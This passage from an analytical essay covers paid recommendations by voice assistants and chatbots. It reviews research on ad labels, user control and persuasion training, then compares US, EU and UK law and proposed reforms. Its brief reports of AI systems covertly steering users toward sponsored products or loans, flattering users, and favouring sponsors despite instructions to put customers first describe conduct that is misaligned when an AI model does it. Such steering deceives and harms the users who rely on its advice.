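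Podcast listeners, by contrast, wanted the label at the very start. The two findings are compatible if the assistant gives its answer first and then puts the label at the start of the ad: "Battery A would suit your torch. Now a paid ad: battery B fits it too." ChatGPT arranges its on-screen ads in roughly this way. This order works only if the provider doesn't sell the first recommendation to an advertiser.

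### Sound cues, a second voice and speakers without screens

In research on podcast ads, listeners thought that a jingle at the start and end of an ad was the most useful addition to a spoken label, because it made them pay attention again. *Disclosure of host-read ads in podcasts*, guidance from CAP, the body that writes Britain's advertising code, draws on this research. It recommends a clear term at the start, and adds that a consistent sound before and after the ad and a fairly short message can help. A sound works less well alone, because the owner of a speaker may learn what a chime means but a guest probably won't, and people who read a transcript because they can't hear the audio will miss it.

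Ads could also use a separate voice. CAP considers podcast ads read by someone other than the host generally identifiable from their context, and its guidance on host-read ads doesn't apply to them. *Should Siri be a source or medium for ads* tested a version of this idea with 264 people, using scenarios in which Siri was either the source of an ad or passed on an ad by a human spokesperson, as a radio does. Among people who used assistants mainly for information, ads from Siri itself made them feel less in control, which led to resistance.

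A separate voice might therefore give listeners a clue that they are hearing an ad and also annoy them less, but less annoyance isn't evidence that they recognised the ad. Using one plain voice for every ad would also prevent advertisers from gaining the advantage that Dubiel and colleagues found for more natural voices. The provider would have to keep that voice for follow-up questions, such as what size pizza the customer wants.

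For a speaker without a screen, a phone can back up the spoken label. Seymour and Such recommend sending confirmation messages to a phone so people can check that an assistant has understood them. The same message could show that a battery is a paid suggestion before the customer buys it. This would make voice shopping a little less convenient, and it wouldn't help when the assistant recommends a restaurant and the listener simply goes there.

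### When explanations reassure and when they alarm

An explanation can tell people more than a label can. The hypothetical assistants in Seymour and Such's survey came in three versions. One worked entirely offline, one used online services from its provider (the "first party"), and one also used services from other companies ("third parties"). In the third version, a person called Morgan asks a smart speaker to order coffee, and the provider passes the request to a coffee company.

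All participants read a basic account of how the assistant worked. Some also read facts about one or more of three topics: its reliability (which the researchers called "trust" information), privacy and security. Using every combination of topics produced eight explanations for each of the three assistants. Participants then rated their concerns on seven-point scales, and the researchers analysed 1,290 responses.

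| Concern | Increase with the provider's online services | Increase with other companies' services too |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant will fail to work as expected | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| A privacy breach is likely | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| A burglary, fraud or similar incident is likely | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Both columns show the change in average concern compared with the offline assistant. People worried more about the online assistant in every respect. Involving other companies clearly added to their worry about fraud and burglary, but barely changed their worry about reliability. It also made people slightly less confident, by 0.33 points compared with the offline assistant, that the manufacturer would get their consent before using their data for other purposes.

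The reliability facts included warnings that the assistant might mishear Morgan, record a conversation by accident or order the wrong thing. People who read these facts were 0.81 points more worried about failures than people who read the privacy facts.

Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations reassured people, even though those explanations described how the provider stores recordings and uses them to personalise its services. They suggest that people may have expected worse, or felt better on learning that somebody had considered the risks. But they report no significant difference between the privacy explanation and the basic account alone. The clear differences were between the privacy explanation and those that described failures or security problems, so it may have alarmed people less than those did rather than reassured them.

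The explanations didn't name the manufacturer or discuss its motives, which may be why they didn't change people's trust in it. So the experiment doesn't show how people would react to learning that a provider earns more from battery B. It suggests that a provider could explain a lot about its assistant, and address some real worries, without changing what people believe about whom the assistant serves.

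Participants also described the assistant in their own words and could reread the explanation as they did so. Nearly all got something right, but nobody mentioned that a skill might copy another skill's name to deceive users, even though a sixth of participants had read about this. People seem to repeat what they already partly know and leave out what is new to them. This tendency would make a hidden commercial agenda hard to explain, because it is new to the user by definition.

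Seymour and Such recommend giving users short explanations when they matter, along with a way to address the problem. Earlier research found that warnings without a remedy make people feel trapped. A notice that Alexa may favour sponsors could easily have that effect if users had no way to ask for unpaid suggestions.

### Recognising a pitch and buying anyway

Brinson, Holiday and George (2024), in *Response to Advertising Delivered by Voice Assistants*, found that recognising an ad did not simply make people less willing to buy. Their experiment covered shopping lists and search queries, and compared replies that worked a brand into the answer with replies that included a traditional commercial. They examined participants' persuasion knowledge, sense of control over the interaction, privacy concerns and "social presence", the feeling of being with someone.

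Persuasion knowledge and social presence together helped a promotion increase people's intention to buy, whereas perceived control and social presence together reduced that intention. Perhaps people who feel they are talking to someone can recognise a pitch and accept it, as they would from a helpful shop assistant, but find it easier to say no when they also feel in control. Voorveld and Araujo's participants likewise followed advice from "Charlie" more readily without being less aware of the persuasion.

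These are links between reported feelings, so they don't prove that giving users more control would make them buy less. But they are a reason not to assume that a label has failed when someone hears it and still buys the product, because that person may have understood the label.

### Letting people choose their ads

*Reducing Reactance to Ads by Voice Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment on user control with 405 people and an assistant app made for the purpose. The researchers varied four features, which gave 16 combinations:

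- whether people could choose which ad topics they did or didn't want
- whether they could delete their voice recordings
- whether they could save their voice so that the app would recognise it better
- whether the app told them that it was tailoring ads automatically and let them opt out, or gave them no notice or opt-out

According to Penn State's *More user control may help ease negative reactions to ads*, participants set their preferences and asked three questions about health and lifestyle, such as "What is a keto diet?" Each answer came with a related ad. Participants then filled in a questionnaire on *reactance*, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom. They reported whether the ad made them angry, felt intrusive or gave them unfavourable thoughts about it.

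No feature reduced reactance on its own. Choosing ad topics reduced it only when the app did not tell people about the automatic tailoring, a result that surprised the researchers. In that case, choosing gave people a greater sense of control and made the ads feel less like a threat to their freedom. Perhaps people who were told about the tailoring felt that their choice counted for less because the app was also choosing for them.

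The effect of ad choice depended on the privacy features. When people could delete recordings, reactance was lower if they had both ad choice and voice recognition, or neither, than if they had only one. When they couldn't delete recordings, ad choice tended to lower reactance with or without voice recognition. A pattern this complicated needs another experiment to confirm it, especially since there were only about 25 people in each of the 16 combinations.

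Whether lower resistance to ads serves the user depends on how the provider achieves it. Someone trying to stop gambling benefits from blocking betting ads, and anyone benefits a little from being less annoyed. But resistance also helps protect people from persuasion, so a provider that lowers it by making people feel in control, without disclosing how it picks the ads, mainly helps the advertiser.

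In the most effective combination in this experiment, people had a real choice of topics, but the benefit depended on their not knowing about the rest. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told Penn State that voice assistants cannot last beyond their initial novelty without ad revenue and that the key is to respect users and give them control. Earning ad revenue and respecting users can go together, but the questionnaire measured how people felt about the ads, which doesn't show whether they ended up with the right product.

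### Training people to recognise persuasion

Training aims to prepare people before they hear an ad. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (2025), the German researchers Markus, Baumann and colleagues tested two online modules, each in a session of about 25 minutes.

The first module explained why people treat machines as human. It began with a 1944 film in which viewers see moving geometric shapes as characters, then covered how a human-like assistant can gain people's trust and get them to reveal more. The second module covered the design features that make assistants seem human, the personality traits that make people susceptible, and ways to resist. In one example, an assistant praises users and asks them questions to keep them talking, and so collects more information about them.

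The researchers tested the first module on 36 students and the second on 34 others. Participants answered the same questions on five-point scales just before and just after the training.

| Average rating, before → after | Human-likeness module | Recognising and resisting module |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that assistants try to persuade and sell | 2.75 → 3.21 | 2.98 → 3.73 |
| Trust in assistants with private information | 2.29 → 1.96 | 2.35 → 1.92 |
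| Belief that one can recognise persuasion | 3.31 → 3.08 | 3.00 → 3.44 |
| Belief that one can avoid being influenced | 3.42 → 3.00 | 3.62 → 3.35 |

Knowledge rose and trust fell after both modules. After the second module, people were more confident that they could recognise persuasion, but not that they could resist it. After the first, they felt less able to resist it. The other changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. Markus and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as a possible "aha" moment, which seems fair, since someone who used to think that ads never worked on them may now have a more accurate view.

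The researchers didn't test people again later, so it is unknown whether any of this lasted. They also had no untrained group for comparison. People who have just read that assistants persuade will tend to agree, and answering the same questions twice can itself change the answers. Nearly half the students used a voice assistant less than once a month or never. A better test would compare how trained and untrained people shop with an assistant a month after the course, without reminding them of it.

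### Informing people and changing what they choose

Disclosure can aim to tell people about a commercial interest and to protect them from its influence. A label can achieve either aim without the other. Someone may hear that battery B's maker paid, consider this, and still buy B because it is a good battery, so the label informs them without changing their choice. Someone else may hear the word "ad", stop listening and buy a worse battery elsewhere, in which case the label changes their choice for the worse.

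Counting sales of the sponsored product therefore isn't enough to tell whether a label helps shoppers. Suppose 60 out of 100 shoppers choose the sponsored battery B, which is the best choice for 30 of them and the wrong one for the other 30. A label that puts off 15 of the 60 helps if B was wrong for all 15 and does harm if B was the best choice for all 15, but sales fall to 45 in both cases.

Warning labels can make people trust a chatbot less without reliably reducing its influence on them. In experiments reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do. Both groups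 trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they were not reliably less convinced that they were right, nor reliably more willing to make up with the other person.

The warnings had little effect on how people saw the chatbot or on how much it influenced them, so the gap between the two is narrower than the paper's title suggests. People's ratings of the chatbot's objectivity changed by only 0.11 standard deviations. The more detailed warning reduced their belief that they were in the right by 0.09, nearly as much, but that estimate is too uncertain to count as an effect. Their willingness to make up changed least, and hardly at all.

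Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their political chatbot's influence by showing people its aim and instructions. People who saw this notice also mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were no angrier. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, however, a warning and a "Sponsored" label did not reliably change how many people chose sponsored books.

One possible explanation is that the political notice was much more specific. It quoted the position the chatbot would argue for and how it would do so. The book shoppers learned which books their chatbot would promote, but not that it would also talk down the others. A spoken equivalent of the political notice might be, "Battery B's maker pays us, and my instructions are to recommend it over better ones." Providers are unlikely to disclose this much voluntarily, and nobody seems to have tested a spoken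 notice like it. The experiments also differed in subject, and people may defend their politics harder than their choice of book.

Providers have a commercial reason to prefer a weak label, because a provider that discloses its ads can look worse than one that says nothing. In *Ads that Talk Back*, people found answers with undisclosed ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who saw the full notice also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

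People may want to know about a commercial interest even if it doesn't change what they buy. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes a survey of 48 people, of whom 64.6% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and only 4.2% acceptable. Many worried that they would miss hidden ads because they trusted the AI. The survey is small, but the worry is reasonable, and a clear label would address part of it even if it didn't affect any purchases.

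Asking people whether they saw a label is a poor way to check that it informed them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares what people buy when a voice assistant's paid recommendations are labeled and when they are not. Such an experiment would need to ask listeners afterwards which product was a paid promotion, and to include a product that was plainly better for them to see who found it.

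## What the law requires and what reforms are proposed

The researchers who tested labels knew which products were sponsored because they had picked those products themselves, but a regulator doesn't have that advantage. Suppose someone asks a speaker without a screen for torch batteries, and the assistant answers, "Battery B would suit your torch," without mentioning that B's maker paid for the suggestion. The buyer's only evidence is a spoken sentence about two seconds long, while the provider has the contract with B's maker, the instructions it gave the language model, the scores of the other batteries and the logs of what the assistant told everyone else who asked.

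The company that gains from the steering therefore holds nearly all the evidence of it, and satisfied buyers won't complain.

General consumer law in the United States, the European Union and Britain probably already prohibits voice assistants from making paid suggestions without labelling them. Lawyers can still argue about how a provider should disclose a payment aloud, how the law applies when nobody paid but the provider favours its own brand of battery, and how anyone would prove the payment or the preference.

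### American law on deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, cover messages that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they believe the message. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, at a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary people can easily follow, so a notice in the Alexa app would not be enough.

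Under the FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising (ads that look like the material around them), an ad can deceive people about whether it is an ad even if everything it says about the product is true. So the provider can't defend recommending battery B just by showing that it suits the torch.

In May 2023, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson extended this thinking to generative AI in *The Luring Test*. He described many chatbots as "effectively built to persuade" and warned, as The Fashion Law reported, that people may trust a machine's answers too readily. According to NYU's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023), he treated manipulation as potentially unlawful when it leads people to act against their own goals, and he singled out ads inside generative AI features. He advised separating paid from unpaid output clearly and telling people when a commercial relationship is steering them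 towards a product. The battery case is almost exactly the situation he described, but his advice is FTC staff guidance and is not legally binding.

The legal test is whether information is likely to matter to people, and the FTC presumes that they care whether a recommendation is independent. A provider might argue that leaving out a label can't have mattered, because a warning and a label didn't reliably change what people chose in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The test doesn't require that the information would have changed people's choices, so I doubt a court would accept this defense.

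The provider has a better defence when it recommends its own brand. Nobody outside the company has paid, and Amazon could argue that everyone knows it sells batteries. It would still have to avoid giving false reasons, such as calling a battery "a top result" when it isn't one.

### A theory of steering that leaves out money

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The statement's reasoning applies well to hidden advertising, although the FTC's announcement mentions only "ideological" aims.

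Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers, and that people reasonably rely on this promise. A company that deliberately builds its system to pursue some other aim without disclosing it may therefore be deceiving them. Honest errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't count as deception. Disclosure can prevent the deception, but only if it is prominent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough.

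The FTC's proposal would be close to a legal definition of a hidden commercial agenda if it said "commercial" instead of "ideological". Inside Privacy reports that the proposal covers "ideological or other objectives", which could include commercial ones. But the FTC wrote it because a presidential order told it to address state laws that require changes to AI output, and it seems not to have adopted a final version.

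The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), they argue that a language model has no neutral state for a developer to restore, since every stage of training involves choices. They regard those choices as editorial judgements that the US Constitution protects, and rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection and ordering of posts as protected expression. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to print a permanent disclaimer about their slant.

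This objection is strong against a federal test of accuracy but much weaker against an advertising label. The groups accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause commercial injury, and they suggest other kinds of disclosure. American courts also give advertising less protection than other speech and often let the government require factual disclosures in it. "B's maker paid for this suggestion" is a factual statement that an official can check without judging the batteries. A law requiring assistants to recommend the best battery would be more vulnerable, because the government would have to decide which one is best.

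### Bills in Congress and the states

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), deals with the battery case directly. It would apply to companies whose AI tools have more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to:

- disclose a paid mention in plain language, with it or before it, and specify the kind of deal
- do the same when a deal affects a general answer, including by leaving out a rival
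- avoid audio effects that make a spoken disclosure less noticeable, such as lower volume or a change of pitch
- never instruct the assistant to deny a commercial relationship when someone asks directly
- let users ask whether a deal affected any answer in the conversation
- keep an up-to-date internal register of the deals that influence answers

The unlabelled suggestion would clearly violate this bill. "Battery B would suit your torch. That was a paid ad" would also violate it, because the disclosure comes too late. The rule on audio effects would ban the lowered voice that Owens and colleagues tested.

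The FTC, state attorneys general and injured users could all enforce the law. A user could claim their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple that amount if the company acted knowingly. Without a sum like this, users would have little reason to sue over small losses, such as paying two dollars too much for a battery.

However, the bill has a large gap. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or something else of value that influences an answer. Amazon can recommend an AmazonBasics battery without any such exchange, so it apparently wouldn't have to make a disclosure even if it did so for its own profit.

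The bill also addresses speech less carefully than text. It requires disclosures to be "visible without scrolling", which can't apply to a speaker without a screen. It doesn't specify whether the assistant must repeat the disclosure when the listener asks a follow-up question. The FTC would have to settle such points in its regulations. The company would keep the register internally, so investigators could demand it but researchers and users couldn't read it.

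In *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), the office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, the bill's sponsor, argues that a search page separates ads from results, while an AI tool often gives a single answer. The office also cites an unnamed study in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored flights. If this is the study by Wu and colleagues, the description slightly overstates its result.

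PolicySoup's *H.R. 10146 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists the bill as before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

States have been more active, mostly on other problems. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Of the 16 enacted laws it lists, 14 require chatbots to disclose to all users that they aren't human. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew that chatbots aren't human, so these laws may add little to what users know about whom a chatbot serves.

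Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts advertising and forbids selling users' health information without consent, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). A chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it identifies the ad and discloses the business relationship behind it, and the company may not use what people tell the chatbot to target ads at them. This is roughly the rule that the battery buyer needs, but it applies to therapy apps. A U.S. Senate committee has approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, whose introductory findings list advertising in chatbots among the risks to minors.

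### The European ban on hidden paid results

European law requires less proof in the battery case. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair, and since 2022 the list has included giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A regulator who relies on the list doesn't have to show that the missing disclosure changed anyone's choice.

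The provider's best reply is probably that one spoken suggestion isn't a set of "search results". That argument seems weak, because the customer asked for a product and the provider's software searched for one. No court seems to have ruled on it.

If the reply worked, the regulator could turn to the directive's more general rules, which forbid traders from hiding a message's commercial purpose when the context doesn't make it obvious. The regulator would then have to show that the omission was likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The evidence on labels makes that harder to prove than one would expect.

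### Replies that match known deceptive patterns

De Conca (2023), in *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons*, argues that assistants were already using deceptive design before they carried much advertising. De Conca collected common assistant replies from Google's and Amazon's promotional and support pages, the study by Owens and colleagues, and hundreds of users' comments on Reddit, then compared the replies with six lists of deceptive patterns known from websites.

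| What happens | Matching pattern | What the pattern does |
|---|---|---|
| "By the way, you can now ask me to turn off the lights" | Nagging | Wears people down with repeated prompts |
| The assistant offers a single "producer's choice" food processor | Price comparison prevention | Makes it hard to compare offers |
| The same offer, if somebody paid for it | Disguised advertising | Presents an ad as a neutral suggestion |
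| The user asks the time and also hears an offer to read out notifications | Misdirection | Draws attention towards another choice |
| The user can subscribe by voice but must cancel in an app | Roach motel | Makes it easy to join and hard to leave |

De Conca adds a pattern called "privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's founder, in which a company gets people to share more data than they meant to. "By the way" suggestions also fit this pattern, because each extra request gives the provider more data. De Conca also coins the term *vocal interference* for spoken misdirection, by analogy with websites that make one button bright and the other grey.

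The matches are persuasive for cancellation and single offers, but less so for nagging, since some of the prompts are useful tips. The Reddit search terms included "Alexa spam" and "Alexa advertising", which help to find annoying replies but can't show how common they are. The match for disguised advertising depended on a payment that De Conca could only assume. Amazon has since begun to sell places among Alexa+'s suggestions, so the open question now is how clearly it discloses aloud that they are paid for.

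### Why European law is hard to apply to speech

A reply that matches a pattern isn't necessarily illegal. De Conca identifies several difficulties, most of which come from laws that assume people read.

The Consumer Rights Directive lists what a seller must tell people before a distance sale. It allows a shorter list where space or time is limited, and the 2019 law that amended it gives voice shopping assistants as an example. The shorter list includes the product's main features, the seller's identity, the total price and the right to withdraw, but not sponsorship. A provider could therefore read out every item without mentioning that the product's maker had paid to promote it, so the duty to disclose the payment has to come from the law on unfair practices.

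De Conca wants the assistant to give more of this information aloud, including how it chose the offer, any extra costs and the buyer's rights. It would then explain how to hear the rest. But six items of 15 words each would take about 36 seconds at an ordinary speaking speed, and De Conca accepts that people might stop listening. Park and colleagues found that listeners lose track of prices, which suggests that a buyer could miss the fact they most need in a long message.

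The law also measures harm by its effect on an average consumer, whom the EU's highest court describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It gives vulnerable groups stricter protection. Neither category fits an otherwise careful person who is tired or in a hurry very well, yet an assistant that has data on its owner's habits can pick such moments. The European Commission's 2021 guidance helps by recognising that vulnerability can depend on the situation, but a regulator would need the provider's logs to establish what the situation was.

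Traders must also meet the standard of "professional diligence", but designers haven't agreed on what that means for voice interfaces. The Dutch consumer authority's 2023 guidelines for online sellers mention voice assistants once, in a reminder to companies that the rules apply to these assistants.

The directive protects "transactional decisions", which include decisions to keep using a service as well as purchases. De Conca therefore argues that it could cover prompts meant only to keep people talking to Alexa. This reading is reasonable, but it needs some limit, because otherwise every helpful tip would create a legal risk.

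The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, matters if the provider chose battery B using what it knew about the customer. It requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the EU's data protection authorities regard deceptive interfaces as generally incompatible with this requirement. De Conca goes further and considers profiling people to find their weak points inherently unfair. But a profile that reveals weak points may also make the assistant useful. De Conca recognises this problem and warns that a ban on every design that influences users would be too broad.

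### The newer European laws

Four newer or planned EU laws seem at first to cover the battery case, but each has a limit.

The *Digital Services Act* requires online platforms to make every ad recognisable as one and to identify who paid for it. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and passes it on to the public. Amazon's store qualifies because outside sellers list their products there. It is less clear whether Alexa qualifies when it reads one of those listings aloud. The act also bans deceptive interfaces, except where the unfair practices directive or the GDPR already applies, so the ban adds little here.

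The *AI Act* has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, distort people's behaviour, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that recommends a slightly worse battery doesn't cause significant harm. One that steers someone in financial trouble towards a payday loan might fall under the ban, and most models in Wu and colleagues' test recommended such loans. The act also requires that people know they are dealing with an AI, but not that they know who is paying for its advice.

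The *Digital Markets Act* is the only one of the four written expressly with voice assistants in mind. It bars the largest companies, called gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above rivals' on certain services, including voice assistants. Its definition of ranking applies even when the assistant gives only one result, so it could stop a provider from always naming its own battery, which the American bill would apparently allow. But the act binds a company only for services that the European Commission has designated, and the first designations, in September 2023, included no voice assistant. As a competition law, it also wouldn't require a label on battery B if B belonged to another company.

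The *Digital Fairness Act* is a planned law on deceptive design, hidden influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. The European Commission consulted the public on it in 2025. It would be a natural place to specify what a voice assistant must disclose aloud, and when.

### Britain

British law is similar in substance to the EU's and has recently become easier to enforce. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 treats hiding a message's commercial intent as a misleading omission, unless that intent is obvious from the context. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

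The British advertising code also requires ads to be obviously identifiable. CAP's advice on podcasts is the nearest guidance for voice assistants, but it concerns hosts who read out ads. Unlike a podcast, an assistant gives each listener a different answer, which nobody can replay later to check.

### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure laws let a provider favor a product for commercial reasons as long as it admits this. A duty of loyalty would require it to put the user first. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. The 2020 paper *AI loyalty* made a related argument about AI systems.

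For a shopping assistant, loyalty would mean giving revenue no weight. The idea is appealing because it would make the benevolence that Mayer and colleagues describe a legal obligation. But Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of a company that makes its money from advertising already owe loyalty to its shareholders. When shareholders' interests conflict with users', one duty has to override the other, and Khan and Pozen feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract from stronger measures.

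A shop's relationship with its customers also differs from a doctor's with patients, and a law that forbade Amazon to consider profit at all would change the nature of its business. A narrower duty might forbid an assistant to recommend a product for its higher profit to the provider when there is good reason to think another product would be better for the user.

Even a duty of loyalty would have to cover what the assistant does as well as what the provider tells it to do. In Wu and colleagues' test, some models favoured sponsors more when told to put the customer first, so a provider could sincerely instruct its assistant to be loyal and still fail its customers.

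### Separating advice from advertising

Another approach is to allow ads but keep them out of the advice. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, find that the main AI services mostly do this already. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot place ads below their answers. Copilot also briefly explains how its ads relate to the conversation, in what Microsoft calls an "ad voice". Google's AI search summaries are a partial exception, since ads can appear within them in some countries.

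The May 2026 survey of services leaves out Alexa+, the most important case for voice. Amazon was already putting sponsored films among the suggestions on Echo Show screens, and in June it described doing the same with products. The survey therefore makes companies seem more cautious, and their boundaries clearer, than they are in voice assistants.

On a speaker, ads have to be separated from answers by time, with the unpaid answer first and the labelled ad afterwards. This order is easy to require and fairly easy to check from recordings. It also removes much of the ad's value to advertisers, because many listeners will accept the answer before the ad begins.

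Qiu and Mei think that separation deals with only the shallowest kind of commercial influence. They distinguish four tiers:

| Tier | What the sponsor changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | Which product the assistant names | "Battery B would suit your torch" |
| Content framing | Which kinds of product or argument the answer favours | The assistant discusses battery torches and barely mentions wind-up ones |
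| Behavioural redirection | What the user or the assistant does next | The assistant places the order with a shop that stocks only B |
| Preference shaping | What the user comes to want | After months of mentions, B seems like the normal choice |

They define commercial influence as the difference a sponsor makes to the chance that the assistant recommends a product or the user picks it:

influence = P(product, with the sponsor's intervention) − P(product, without it)

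Framing can produce such a difference even if the assistant never names the product. Suppose a person asks how to prepare for a power cut. They have a 40% chance of buying battery B if the answer is mainly about battery torches, and a 5% chance if it is mainly about wind-up torches. An unsponsored assistant gives each answer half the time, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%. If B's maker pays for the assistant to discuss battery torches 80% of the time, the chance becomes 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%. The payment raises the chance of a sale by 10.5 percentage points, and the answers contain no mention of B that could be labelled as sponsored.

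The House bill's clause on general answers is meant to cover this, but most other rules were written for cases where the product is visible. Redirection may be even harder to notice, because an assistant that books through one travel site leaves out every hotel the site doesn't list. The choice of company already matters, since Alexa+ now orders pizzas and buys concert tickets through outside companies.

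Qiu and Mei don't regard all such influence as harmful, since a sponsor may draw attention to something the user needs. They argue that a trustworthy intervention must be ethically acceptable, and that someone must also be able to identify that it happened, estimate how much difference it made, and contest it by discounting it, opting out or reversing it. A spoken label on battery B helps with identification, but the listener still can't tell how the assistant would have answered without the payment, and can contest the suggestion only if there is an easy way to ask for an unpaid one.

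The framework's weak point is establishing what the assistant would say without the commercial influence. A language model's answers vary, and its training gives it preferences that no sponsor paid for, so the comparison needs a neutral baseline that Qiu and Mei admit nobody has yet defined well. For a paid deal, the same assistant with the deal switched off is a sensible baseline. For a shop that has trained its assistant on its own product pages, there may be no earlier, neutral version to compare it with.

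### Audits and access to logs

Outside researchers, such as Iqbal and colleagues and Dash and colleagues, have had to rely on inference, and the companies settled the lawsuits over accidental recordings before a court could establish what they had done.

An auditor with access to the provider's system could test for paid influence by sending the same requests with a deal switched on and then off. Suppose the assistant names battery B 20% of the time without the deal and 25% with it. By the standard sample-size formula, about 1,100 requests in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer could run them in an afternoon. An outsider can't run this test, because they don't know which deals exist and can't switch them off.

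The main objections to audits are about privacy, secrecy and gaming. Real logs contain people's conversations at home, and opening them to researchers could do more harm than a few biased product suggestions. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by using artificial requests. Providers will also object to revealing how they rank products, though a confidential audit needn't publish the formula. Gaming is harder to prevent, since a provider might recognise an auditor's requests and treat them differently. Tests on new accounts will also miss influence that builds up over months as an assistant stores information about its owner.

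The Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of their ads. An archive of spoken ads, with the exact wording and the sponsor's name, would supply much of the information missing from Amazon's advertising pages. American law has nothing similar for assistants. The register in the House bill would come closer if companies had to file it with the FTC.

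### Bans and versions without advertising

The simplest rule would ban paid placement in an assistant's advice. OpenAI already promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, Anthropic refuses all ads, and Perplexity, an AI search company, says advertisers cannot pay to appear in its product listings. A ban would make these voluntary promises enforceable, and Amazon would have to change its business the most.

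A general ban would also have drawbacks. It would take away one way for new companies to get noticed, and American courts might find it an excessive restriction on truthful advertising when a label would do. It could also push money into less visible channels, including ones that don't involve paying the provider. Qiu and Mei cite research in which website owners raised their visibility in AI answers by up to about 40% by adding features such as quotations and statistics. In another study, manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

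A ban limited to loans, investments and medical products would be easier to defend. Mistakes there are serious, and users often can't judge the advice. Greubel and colleagues also found that a chatbot could push many people towards the worse of two funds even after disclosing its interest.

Providers can also sell a version without ads. This requires no new law and suits people who would rather pay, but the assistant would still steer everyone else, including the people an overpriced flight or loan would hurt most. Unless the promise of no ads also covers the provider's own products, a subscriber might stop hearing about an advertiser's battery but still hear about the provider's battery first.
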